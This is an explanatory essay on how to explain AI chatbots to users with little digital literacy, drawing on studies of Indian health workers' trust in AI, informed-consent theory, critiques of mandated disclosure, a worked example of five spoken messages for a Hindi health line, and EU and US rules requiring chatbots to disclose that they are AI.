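# Explaining AI systems to users with little digital literacy: what they are, what they remember and where they fail

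## The users, the systems and the evidence

Some users of AI systems have little digital literacy and have never learned how software works. Explaining a system to them means telling them what it is, what it keeps and where it goes wrong. One such user might be a mother in a village in northern India whose child has had a cough for three days. On the phone she shares with her husband, she records a question in Hindi and sends it to a health line on WhatsApp. Within a minute she receives a voice message with advice about fluids, fever and when to see a doctor. A computer program, not a nurse, has turned her speech into text, composed the reply and read it aloud. She now has to decide whether the child can stay at home.

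Sharing a phone in this way is common. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh. Of the 17 who used smartphones, 12 shared them with their families. One left hers at home whenever her husband wanted it, and he read her messages and told her when one concerned work. An explanation shown only at first use on a shared phone reaches whoever is holding it at the time, who may be a child.

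### Digital literacy and AI literacy

Digital literacy is the ability to find, use and judge information and services on digital devices. AI literacy means knowing enough about how AI systems work to judge when to use and trust them. Researchers define both terms differently. Kim, Sim and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support*, define digital literacy as the effective use of technology for communication, collaboration and participation, which puts less weight on judging information. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, treat AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI and measure it with multiple-choice tests, though a person could do well on such a test and still fail to notice a bad answer about malaria.

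Both are separate from reading ability and intelligence. The 21 health workers in Uttar Pradesh had all been to school, 17 to high school or beyond, and kept written registers for their job. None used a computer, and all told the interviewers they knew nothing about artificial intelligence. One had two or three mobile phones in the house but left her daughter-in-law to operate them. Yet after watching a video of an app that diagnosed pneumonia through a phone's camera, nine reasoned that it must be looking for visible signs of the illness, such as the baby's breathing. Kim and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Maryland who had used public help with digital skills, and found that they placed undue trust in AI, even though 17 held a bachelor's degree or higher.

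Data on how many people lack basic digital skills are incomplete. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). In low-income countries, 32% are online, and 57% of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Being online is only weak evidence of skill, however. ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025) counts people as having at least basic skills overall if they have done one relevant activity in each of five areas, including communication, content creation and problem solving. Only eight countries reported that overall level, and the share of internet users who reached it ranged from 16% to 74%, so at least a quarter of internet users in each country fell short of a low bar.

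The gaps vary by skill, which matters when designing an explanation. Nearly all internet users, urban and rural, have communication skills, but rural users lag well behind in content creation and problem solving, so someone who regularly sends voice messages may never have changed a setting.

The data on what people do with AI are better than the data on how many people use it. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in four countries, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

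| Country | Users | Conversations | Median per user | Uses that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 51 | Health and wellness |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 91 | Current affairs, religious questions |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 62 | Health and wellness, self-reflection |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 55 | Urdu–English translation, religious questions |

Personal matters made up 55 to 64% of conversations in every country. The share in which people expressed feelings or confided something, rather than asking for information or handing over a task, grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. All the participants did paid piecework online, two thirds were men, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn against reading the results as national rates. The study also left out people who reach AI through WhatsApp, as the mother with the coughing child does.

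Open Magazine's *In AI India Trusts* reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries in which 92% of the Indian respondents used AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. That figure can hardly be true of India as a whole, since many Indians are still offline.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Developers build the model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. To answer a question, the model treats the question as the text so far, picks a likely next word or part of a word, adds it to the end and repeats this until the answer is complete. In further training, people or other programs score whole answers, and developers use the scores to push the output towards the helpful,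 courteous manner that users recognise. Many systems also search the web or a store of documents before answering and place the results beside the question, which gives the model better material to continue from.

Suppose the mother asks how much of a cough syrup to give. The reply starts with "Give her", and a number has to come next. The program might assign a 60% chance to 5, 25% to 10 and the rest to other numbers (these figures are invented). If the right dose is 5 but the program picks 10, it still finishes the sentence with "ml, twice a day, after food". The wrong answer has the same grammar and tone as the right one, and the synthetic voice sounds equally confident reading either.

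Such a program also learns how answers are usually phrased more easily than it learns facts. The phrasing of medical advice recurs millions of times in the training text, so the program reproduces it almost perfectly. The name of a pesticide sold in one district may appear only twice, or only in a language with little writing online. Fluency is therefore a poor sign that an answer is true, and probably poorest on the local questions that farmers and patients are most likely to ask. It is a more reliable sign in people, who tend to hesitate when they don't know the answer, and listeners judge machines the same way. Spoken questions add another source of error, because the program may mishear the name of a medicine and give a correct answer about a different one.

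Experienced users also misunderstand how chatbots produce answers. CNTI (2026), a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed 53 relatively early adopters of chatbots in India and the United States in October 2025. *Where Information Comes From* reports that they often reasoned by analogy with human thinking. They assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the sources it linked to, so its answer must match them. CNTI adds that researchers have found false statements to be mathematically inevitable with current technology. Some errors are therefore to be expected, but this finding doesn't indicate how many, and a system that declines to answer when it is unlikely to be right will make fewer.

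### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system's answers will be good, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer and acting on it. A user can have one without the other. A mother may doubt the health line and follow its advice anyway because the clinic is two hours away, or she may praise it warmly and then ask her aunt. Most surveys measure trust, but users are helped or harmed through reliance.

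Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

An example shows why all of these terms are needed. Suppose the health line gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong. A user who accepts all ten makes eight good decisions and over-relies twice. After a stern warning, she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but she rejects half of each. She now over-relies only once, but she also rejects four right answers, so her good decisions fall from eight to five. The warning may still be worthwhile if the wrong answers are dangerous enough, as they sometimes are in medicine. But a drop in trust, or even in over-reliance, does not by itself show that an explanation has helped.

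### What users believe at the outset

Few studies have recorded in detail what people with little digital experience believe about AI, but one covers the health workers in Uttar Pradesh. Between June and August 2020, Okolo and colleagues sent each of them a two-and-a-half-minute video and then interviewed her by telephone. In the video, a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone app, which identifies pneumonia. The script mentions that the app works most of the time but sometimes makes mistakes. Seventeen of the 21 health workers still said they would trust the app and believe it to be correct, and a few said this was because it was a machine. Participants also thought that an app able to detect pneumonia could detect other conditions, and between them they named cancer, pregnancy problems and hunger.

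The interviews by Okolo and colleagues gave mixed evidence of how far health workers trust AI, although Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as showing that workers often attributed infallibility to it. When asked whom they would believe if the app contradicted their own diagnosis, six workers chose the app. Fifteen expected to recognise a wrong diagnosis from their own experience, and only one considered that she might miss it. If they thought the app was wrong, twelve said they would run it again, and some would repeat the test until it gave the diagnosis they already believed. Repeating the test this way cannot correct a worker's own mistake, because she stops as soon as the app agrees with her. Okolo and colleagues thought it more likely that in practice workers would not challenge the app at all.

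The workers in that study were reacting to a story about a tool that reads images, rather than using a working app, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Later work with chatbots has had broadly similar results. *ASHABot* (2024) reports that Indian community health workers trusted a WhatsApp chatbot's answers and treated it as an authority. Sehgal and colleagues gave 20 health workers in rural Rajasthan a chatbot for rehearsing conversations about family planning. Several suggested uses it was not meant for, such as playing its audio to a patient's relatives or asking it clinical questions. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which health workers preferred chatbot advice in the form of a story, and relied on it uncritically when the case was ambiguous. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues went on to examine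 how such workers interpret an AI system's explanations of its own output.

Patients may not share these views. Nineteen of the 21 workers in Uttar Pradesh thought a patient would believe the health worker over the app, but a mother who writes to a health line from home has no health worker with her.

Acceptance of AI in India extends well beyond health workers. *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022) drew on 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people in India, and 79.2% of the survey respondents said they accept AI decisions. Kapania and colleagues call this "AI authority", meaning that AI has a legitimised power to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Later surveys found similar levels of trust. In the 47-country survey, 76% of Indian respondents were willing to trust AI, against 46% worldwide. Ipsos (2026) found that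 63% of online Indians fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output.

Rural people elsewhere may have less settled opinions. *Generative AI-Driven Decision-Making for Disease Control and Pandemic Preparedness Model 4.0* (2025) reports a survey of about 260 people in rural Bangladesh, most of them men. It found that 48% trusted generative AI to predict disease and 11% did not, leaving about 40% who gave neither answer. The survey is a weak source, but it would not be surprising if many people with little experience of the technology were undecided.

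Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more inclined to use AI. Most people expect the reverse, and all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy. The studies used country-level data from 27 countries, a sample of 234 undergraduates, and five online panels of 401 to 1,099 people, one of them representative of the United States. The undergraduates took a 25-question test and rated their willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments on a five-point scale. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers would correspond to a difference of about half a point.

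Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. In the last study, the link reversed for tasks that do not seem to require distinctly human qualities. A health line involves both kinds of task, since consoling a worried parent seems to require those qualities and working out a dose does not. The country-level result deserves less weight than the others because its measure of literacy combines AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, which describe a country's AI workforce better than what ordinary citizens know.

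A reanalysis has since narrowed the finding. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) returned to the one study that had asked about past use of real products, with 401 participants, and separated writing tools such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps. The link was strong for the non-writing tools. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool rose from 50% among people with very low AI literacy to 82% among those with very high literacy. For writing tools, it rose only from 27% to 35%. This smaller link was statistically indistinguishable from zero after adjustment for age, income and several other traits, though it reappeared with the control variables that Tully and colleagues had used. The undergraduate study did find the link for a chatbot, so it remains unclear whether the link holds for the kind of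 system that runs a health line.

Even if the link holds, receptivity means wanting to use AI, and a person can be eager to use a chatbot without believing its mistakes. Also, Tully and colleagues tested students and members of online panels, most of whom will have had far more practice with computers than a first-time user in a village.

Three bodies of research are relevant to explaining an AI system to that first-time user, and each studied different people. Consent trials in global health enrolled patients and research volunteers in low- and middle-income countries, many of whom read little or not at all, but they had to understand a medical study or a treatment, not an AI system. Trials of AI disclosure vary what participants learn about the system, and have recruited mainly internet users in richer countries. Experiments on reliance, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues on health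 risks, examine when people follow an AI system's advice, and recruit mostly from online panels and universities. The Indian health workers are among the participants in AI studies most similar to the mother with the shared phone, but they have medical training and a standing in their villages that she lacks.

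## Deciding what users must understand

Someone who runs a health line could explain it for an hour and still leave things out, so they have to decide which few facts the mother with the coughing child must understand before she acts on a reply. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued over a similar decision, called informed consent, since at least the 1970s.

The theory of informed consent does not fit this case perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines consent as something one person gives to another person's action on her, such as an operation. If a charity runs the health line and stores the mother's voice recording, it is acting on her in roughly this sense and needs her consent. When she hears the advice and keeps the child at home, she is the one acting, so nobody needs her consent. The theory is still useful there because a patient weighing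 a doctor's advice is in much the same position, and the most relevant court cases are about advice.

### Five elements and a dispute about one of them

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) sets out the common view that consent is valid when five conditions hold: the person has the capacity to decide, she decides voluntarily, the other party discloses the relevant information, she understands it, and she decides to consent. Valid consent releases the other party from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut her.

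The dispute is over whether valid consent requires understanding. Trials of consent procedures confirm that patients regularly fail to grasp basic facts their doctors have disclosed. Dougherty points out that if valid consent requires understanding, malpractice is widespread. And if no feasible reform would secure understanding, insisting on it would deprive people of valuable treatment and research.

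*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who substantially understands a proposal, and is not controlled by others, authorises someone to carry it out. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form. A hospital can easily obtain the signature without the authorisation. For autonomous authorisation, a patient must understand what she is authorising and that she is authorising it. It does not matter where she learned this, so a patient who is herself a specialist needs no briefing.

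A deployer that took this view would have to find out what the mother had understood and explain again whatever she had got wrong. It could not treat a tap on "I agree" as evidence that she understood, but it could fully accept an understanding she had gained from her sister or the village health worker. Checking each person's understanding is difficult because the line may have thousands of users and its staff meet none of them. Turning away everyone who failed a quiz would exclude the people with the fewest other places to ask.

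Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as communication between two parties. What the doctor says must not mislead the patient, and she must be able to follow it and judge whether to believe it. Dougherty reads them as requiring that she understand whatever the doctor must disclose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, they also argue that restoring trust and deterring abuse do not require patients to hear or understand every risk, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. By this standard, the health line needs a spoken explanation in Hindi that tells the mother who runs the service and how she can check a reply. It also cannot use a photograph of a nurse as its profile picture, even beside a true statement that the replies are automatic, because a user who cannot read the statement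 still sees the nurse.

Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), ask instead whether the transaction was fair to both sides. PRIM&R's tribute, *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, explains that their model does not require comprehension for valid consent, but ends up unsure whether to agree. Miller and Wertheimer object that requiring autonomous authorisation leaves researchers unable to tell when a participant's consent is valid, and threatens any reasonable limit on how much they must do to make people understand. On their account, a deployer that has explained the line plainly and takes no commission on cough syrup may rely on the mother's choice, even if she has misunderstood part of the explanation. The weak point is that the deployer will usually judge its own fairness.

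Dougherty adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that fits AI systems well. Officials dig up hazardous waste in order to move it, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and is hurt. The officials want to reply that the pedestrian chose to go in. But they had a duty to dig only for a good reason, to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger and to publicise the risk. If they failed in these duties, and the failure explains the pedestrian's choice, they cannot use that choice as an excuse. A deployer that answers a complaint by pointing to its warning is in the same position, and people may fairly ask what else it did to make the system safe.

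A health line can draw on all of these accounts. A child could die if a user misses certain facts, so the deployer should aim for users to understand those facts, though it can realistically check this only in a sample of people like the mother. For everything else, it is enough that users can get the information easily and that nothing misleads them. Some philosophers also hold that consent is valid when a person knows she understands poorly and goes ahead with that in mind. This view suits users with little digital literacy. The mother doesn't need to know how a language model works, as long as she is aware of that gap and takes it into account when she uses the reply.

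### The case against relying on disclosure

All of this assumes that telling people things works. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that it mostly doesn't, at least when a law requires one party to give another a standard set of facts. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such laws in three US states, then reviewed the research on whether this kind of disclosure improves decisions.

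The results were poor even where people tried hard. One study of conversations between doctors and patients found that 9% of decisions met the criteria for a complete discussion. In another, researchers wrote to patients about how health plans pay doctors, then telephoned them, quizzed them and repeated the points. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions. A software company promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to any user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

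Ben-Shahar and Schneider put this down to how people live and decide, and not to bad drafting. Many people would rather not make complicated decisions at all. The lists are long because any item might matter to somebody. A doctor prescribing one common drug could mention stomach bleeding, hepatitis, hives and life-threatening allergic reactions, and the drug is aspirin. Law-makers also consider each disclosure singly, while the public receives all of them at once. Nor does speech solve the problem, because a listener who pauses over an unfamiliar word finds that the speaker has moved on. (A WhatsApp voice message is better in this respect, since the mother can play it again.)

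They also argue that disclosure widens inequality, which is the most serious objection where users have little digital literacy. Educated people can find, interpret and use what a company discloses, but everyone pays for the disclosure. The money and attention might have gone to something that helped less educated people more.

Disclosure can also end up serving whoever makes it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that a court may be less willing to strike down an oppressive contract term once the company has formally disclosed it. *Informed consent for HIV cure research in South Africa* (Staunton, 2015) describes how research consent forms, which began as a way to inform participants, have become increasingly legalistic documents that institutions use to protect themselves from litigation.

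Staunton also gathers evidence that South African research participants understood little about their studies. At one antenatal clinic, 93% thought they could not withdraw. Participants in an influenza trial had a community meeting, a talk with a nurse and another with a doctor, but still did not understand that some of them would receive a dummy treatment (placebo). Of these participants, 38% said they would not have continued if they had known they would get one. These surveys show that a deployer can carry out every step of a careful procedure and still leave people badly misinformed. They don't show that legal drafting caused the confusion, and the influenza trial relied on conversation as well as forms.

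By 2014 Ben-Shahar had taken a harder line, writing in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, which introduces a book of the same name written with Schneider, that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good" (Ben-Shahar, 2014). In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of the evidence but rejects the blanket conclusion. Food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display a hygiene grade. Similar grades brought no health benefit in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A, or in New York, where a restaurant's score one year hardly predicted its score the next. Bubb asks what Los Angeles did differently. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings also fell significantly after US law required nutrition labels on all dressings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had conceded in 2010 that very simple information sometimes helps,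 and had given the Los Angeles grades as their example.

Frightening users into caution can make some of their beliefs less accurate, as Bubb's example of cigarette warnings shows. A picture of diseased lungs on a packet tends to raise every smoker's estimate of the danger, but only 41.5% of smokers in the survey data Bubb used underestimated the risk of dying from a smoking-related illness. The picture would make their beliefs more accurate and those of the other 58.5% less so. An alarming message about AI would have much the same effect, helping users who trust the system too much and misleading those who already trust it too little.

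Applying Ben-Shahar and Schneider to AI raises a further difficulty. They suggest that people facing a hard decision mostly want advice, not data, and that policy should look to advice too. But the health line already gives advice, and the mother has to decide how far to rely on it. Some information about the adviser is therefore unavoidable, and some is compulsory whatever its effect, such as the notice that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires for many chatbots. Deployers can still apply the critics' lessons by keeping the list very short, tying each item to something the user can do, and asking each time whether changing the product would work better.

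### Which facts are material

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients. Under the professional standard, doctors disclose what doctors conventionally disclose. Under the reasonable-person standard, they disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. Under the individual standard, they disclose whatever the particular patient would find relevant given her own aims, even unreasonable ones.

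British law moved away from the professional standard in a case about childbirth. A pregnant woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Informed consent*, her doctor did not routinely mention this risk to diabetic women because she thought a grave problem for the baby was very unlikely and expected that women who heard of the risk would choose a caesarean. But the fact that a risk would change a patient's decision is a good reason to disclose it.

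Under the older rule, the Bolam test, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what she did. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test for the disclosure of risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The judges reasoned that how much a doctor tells patients does not depend on medical learning, so the test would excuse differences that reflect only how much respect doctors think they owe patients. They endorsed a test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. Under it, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The patient in *Rogers* was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

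Whether a risk is material does not depend only on its size. The UK Supreme Court cited a case about a risk of around 1% that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage, a risk that a doctor might dismiss but a mother might think grave. However, the court held in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives. If ten treatments exist and a doctor rules out six with the support of responsible medical opinion, she need discuss only the other four. One of the court's reasons was to avoid bombarding the patient with information.

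For AI systems, a professional standard would leave the choice of what users must understand to industry habit, which is usually to give a generic disclaimer. The reasonable-person standard is better, as long as the deployer imagines the right person. In the mother's case, that person shares a phone and lives two hours from a clinic, and few product managers will think of her without being prompted.

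The individual standard is impractical for a leaflet but partly workable for a conversational program. If a woman asks about contraception, the program should tell her then, without waiting for her to ask, that the reply will stay on a phone her family uses. The judges in Montgomery quoted a warning against discarding the second limb merely because a patient did not ask certain kinds of questions, and people who have never learned how software works often cannot know what to ask.

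Dozens of facts about an AI system would still pass the "likely to attach significance" test. For choosing messages, it is more useful to treat information as material only if it would change what a user decides to do. The division of labour in McCulloch also applies here. Engineers and clinicians establish what the line can do and how it fails, but they are poorly placed to say which of those facts would change a mother's decision.

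### Mapping the hazard and interviewing users

The mental-models approach is a way to decide what users must understand. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon decays within days and ventilation removes it, but some householders reasoned that radioactivity lasts, so a contaminated house must be ruined for good and there was little point in testing it. A leaflet could list many true facts about radon without addressing the belief that was stopping people from testing.

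The first step is to map, with experts, how the harm comes about. For the health line, the map might run backwards from a child with pneumonia who reaches the clinic too late. Her mother waited because the reply recommended fluids and rest. Perhaps the mother had not mentioned that the child was breathing fast, or the program misrecognized her speech, or it produced a wrong answer from correct information. Nobody stepped in because no staff read the messages.

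The next step is to interview intended users, starting with open questions. Asking "What happens after you send the message?" will bring out beliefs that asking "Did you know this is an AI?" would miss, because the second question gives the answer away. It is worth listening for the beliefs that came up in Uttar Pradesh and in CNTI's interviews, such as that an app for pneumonia can detect other illnesses or that a chatbot has "understood" its sources.

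Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as We Describe It* that people bring to language models the expectations they formed with older technologies and even with other people. They analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about the use of these models in health, and found that these rarely explained how the models generate text. The material was all in English and ended in December 2024, so it is only a rough guide to what a Hindi speaker has heard.

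A few dozen interviews can show that some users hold a belief, but not how many do, so the deployer then runs a larger survey with fixed questions. The deployer compares users' beliefs with the map and writes messages only for differences that affect a decision. A mother who thinks the program runs inside her phone is wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect what she does for the child. If she thinks the program can hear the child's breathing in the background of the recording, she won't describe it, and the reply will be worse. The deployer tests the draft messages on new users before adopting them.

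### Mistaking a program for a nurse

One gap in understanding is worth looking for separately because it concerns the whole relationship. In medical research it is called the therapeutic misconception. A trial participant assumes that the doctors will make every decision in her best clinical interest, as they would in ordinary care, when they are following the needs of the trial. Staunton distinguishes this from therapeutic misestimation, which is overrating the benefit or underrating the risk, and from therapeutic optimism, which is being unduly hopeful that the research will succeed. Staunton cites Horng and Grady's argument that misestimation is tolerable when the risk or benefit is not large, but that the misconception is not tolerable because the participant has misunderstood what she is choosing.

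Users of a health line can go wrong for different reasons. One mother may believe that a nurse is answering, or that the program does a nurse's job. She then assumes that somebody has taken on her child's case and will notice if the child gets worse, so she takes silence as good news. Another mother knows that a program is answering but overestimates its accuracy, so she needs to hear about its errors. A third understands all of this but hopes for the best because the trip to the clinic costs a day's wages, and no message will help her much.

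People can mistake a chatbot's reply for an official decision. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot with a ministry's logo whether he qualifies for crop insurance. It says he does, and he never files the form because he thinks the ministry has approved him. Telling him that he is talking to an AI may not help, since he may well think the ministry's computer makes such decisions. He needs to know that the reply is not a decision and that he still has to apply.

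A deployer can't use figures from HIV and influenza trials to estimate how many of its users make this mistake, but research on the therapeutic misconception suggests where to look for causes. Staunton worries that the word "cure" in a study's aims may be enough to cause the misconception, and reports a recommendation to say "remission" instead. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who blames both bad consent forms and the constant messages to patients that equate taking part in research with treatment. A health line called "Doctor Didi" (*didi* is Hindi for elder sister), with a white coat in its logo, shows the mother a misleading message every time she opens it.

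### From twenty facts to five messages

Suppose a charity runs the mother's health line and its staff have written down twenty true facts about it. The line and its details are invented, but the facts are of the kind that appear in real notices. Five of them survive, each reworded as something to say aloud in Hindi:

1. A computer answers you. No nurse hears your message, and nobody will call you back.
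2. It cannot see or hear your child. Say how old she is and how she is breathing.
3. It can sound sure and be wrong. Ask the health worker before you give any medicine.
4. If she breathes fast, cannot drink or will not wake, go to the clinic now.
5. Anyone who uses this phone can play these messages.

Each of the first four messages breaks a link in the map. Message 1 corrects the mistaken belief that somebody is watching over the child, and message 2 changes what the mother tells the program. Message 3 gives her a check to make before a wrong dose does harm. Message 4 is there because the line cannot send help, and it protects the child even if the mother has misunderstood everything else. A clinician should decide which danger signs it lists. Message 5 concerns a different harm, a relative overhearing something private, which is a real possibility where families share phones.

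The other fifteen facts go, for these reasons:

| True fact | Reason for cutting it |
|---|---|
| The program builds replies by picking likely next words | This explains why errors sound confident; message 3 gives the consequence |
| A large US company built the language model | She cannot choose another model |
| Most of the model's training text was in English | She has no other language to switch to |
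| The model got 88% of questions right in a medical exam | The figure does not show which of her replies are wrong |
| The program sometimes mishears the names of medicines | The line can repeat the name and ask her to confirm it |
| The program searches official guidelines before replying | She would do nothing differently |
| Doctors reviewed 500 sample replies before launch | She may conclude that a doctor checks hers |
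| The program keeps the child's age for later conversations | The line can state the age when it uses it, so that she can correct it |
| The charity stores voice recordings for 90 days | This needs a separate request for consent |
| The same question can produce different replies | Message 3 offers a better check than asking again |
| The program covers only pregnancy and children under five | The line can say so when someone asks about anything else |
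| The line has no licence to prescribe | Message 3 already tells her what to do about medicines |
| The charity's terms exclude liability for wrong advice | This protects the charity and gives her nothing to act on |
| A foundation pays for the line | She would do nothing differently, though she might if a drug company paid |
| The line works day and night | She will discover this without any risk |

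Some of these cuts are debatable. Storing recordings is the only item on the list for which the charity needs consent in the strict sense, and data-protection law may prescribe what the charity has to say about it. Asking for that consent separately keeps the question from getting lost among warnings about illness. If interviews showed that women stopped asking about contraception once they knew about the recordings, the fact that recordings are stored would be material and would have to replace another item.

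Cutting the point about differing replies is also doubtful. A mother could keep repeating her question until she gets the answer she hopes for, much as many of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh would have rerun the app. Under Message 3, she would ask a person instead, but that only works if a health worker is within reach. Where there isn't one, the charity needs a different instruction, perhaps to phone a pharmacist who has agreed to take calls.

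All fifteen facts can remain available. If a user asks who pays for the line or where her recording goes, she should get a true answer, which the charity should write and record in advance so that the model does not compose it.

Even five messages, which total 72 words in English, may be too many to play at once. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report an estimate by the psychologist Richard Rogers that people can probably process fewer than 75 words of a Miranda warning, the statement of rights that US police read to suspects. A mother with a sick child is unlikely to be calmer than a suspect. The charity could play messages 1 and 4 at the start, ask about the child's age and breathing during the conversation, and save the warning about medicines for replies that mention one.

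## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The first of the charity's five messages tells the mother that a computer is answering her and that no nurse is listening. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person is called identity disclosure, and the European Union and several US states now require it by law. Disclosure is harder to get right than it sounds. In one trial, people saw a prominent AI label, remembered it and were persuaded just as much as people without it. In another, a company lost about one call in nine because of a single sentence of disclosure.

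### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. A charity that builds and runs its own chatbot is therefore both provider and deployer.

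The EU amended the Act that summer through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus", which was published on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas. *You Talkin' to Me* (2026), a guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 50(1). The only extension within Article 50 gave older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Breaches of the article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

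The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on the article two weeks before it took effect. They are not binding, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the article, but regulators will use the guidelines as their starting point. The guidelines are unusually specific about users with little digital literacy.

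A provider may skip telling users that they are talking to an AI only if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. The provider must consider an average member of its expected audience, allowing for that audience's digital and AI literacy, and that person must have almost no doubt that an AI is answering. The provider cannot use the exception if the system is open to the general public, including people with lower AI literacy, for whom it is less obvious that an AI is answering. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

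The guidelines also list disclosures that are insufficient on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", a general notice that a website uses AI, and a technical statement that the system uses "LLMs" (large language models). On the telephone, a tone can support a spoken statement but not replace it.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The Commission interprets this as each person's first interaction, so it wants the notice at least once at the start of a session. This suits a shared phone, where the mother's husband may be the next to open the chat.

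One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples include people with lower literacy, health advice, legal and financial help, and AI companions. A health line for village mothers matches two of these, lower literacy and health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that she is confused about it. None of this binds a line that serves only users in India, though the charity could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

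The comparable US rules cover companion chatbots, which most of the laws define as programs with humanlike features that sustain a relationship across many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that nine more take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous notice that the user is communicating with an AI. Some states require it at the outset, and others require repeated or persistent notices in long conversations. Several states impose stricter duties when the user is a minor. Washington's law goes furthest by requiring providers to prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, a duty that several other states impose only for minors.

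Most of these laws would not cover a health line, since all but Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. Their restrictions on posing as a professional are still relevant. Several states forbid a provider to let its chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the restriction to other licensed professions, including health care providers and attorneys, so "Doctor Didi" would be a poor choice of name for a companion there.

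### Labels, provenance tools and answering when asked

The law does not prescribe a method of disclosure. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compares three methods. An interface label is a notice on the screen or a recorded announcement before a call. Provenance tools detect signs of machine origin in the content itself, such as a watermark hidden in the audio. With model disclosure, the model states that it is an AI, and Gausen and colleagues argue that it should always do so when a user asks.

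Labels are easy to add, and they reach people who would never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. But deployers decide whether to include them, and fraudsters will leave them out. People also stop noticing labels they see repeatedly, and those who cannot read get no help from written ones. Gausen and colleagues reproduce the notices from two well-known chatbots and remark on the small type.

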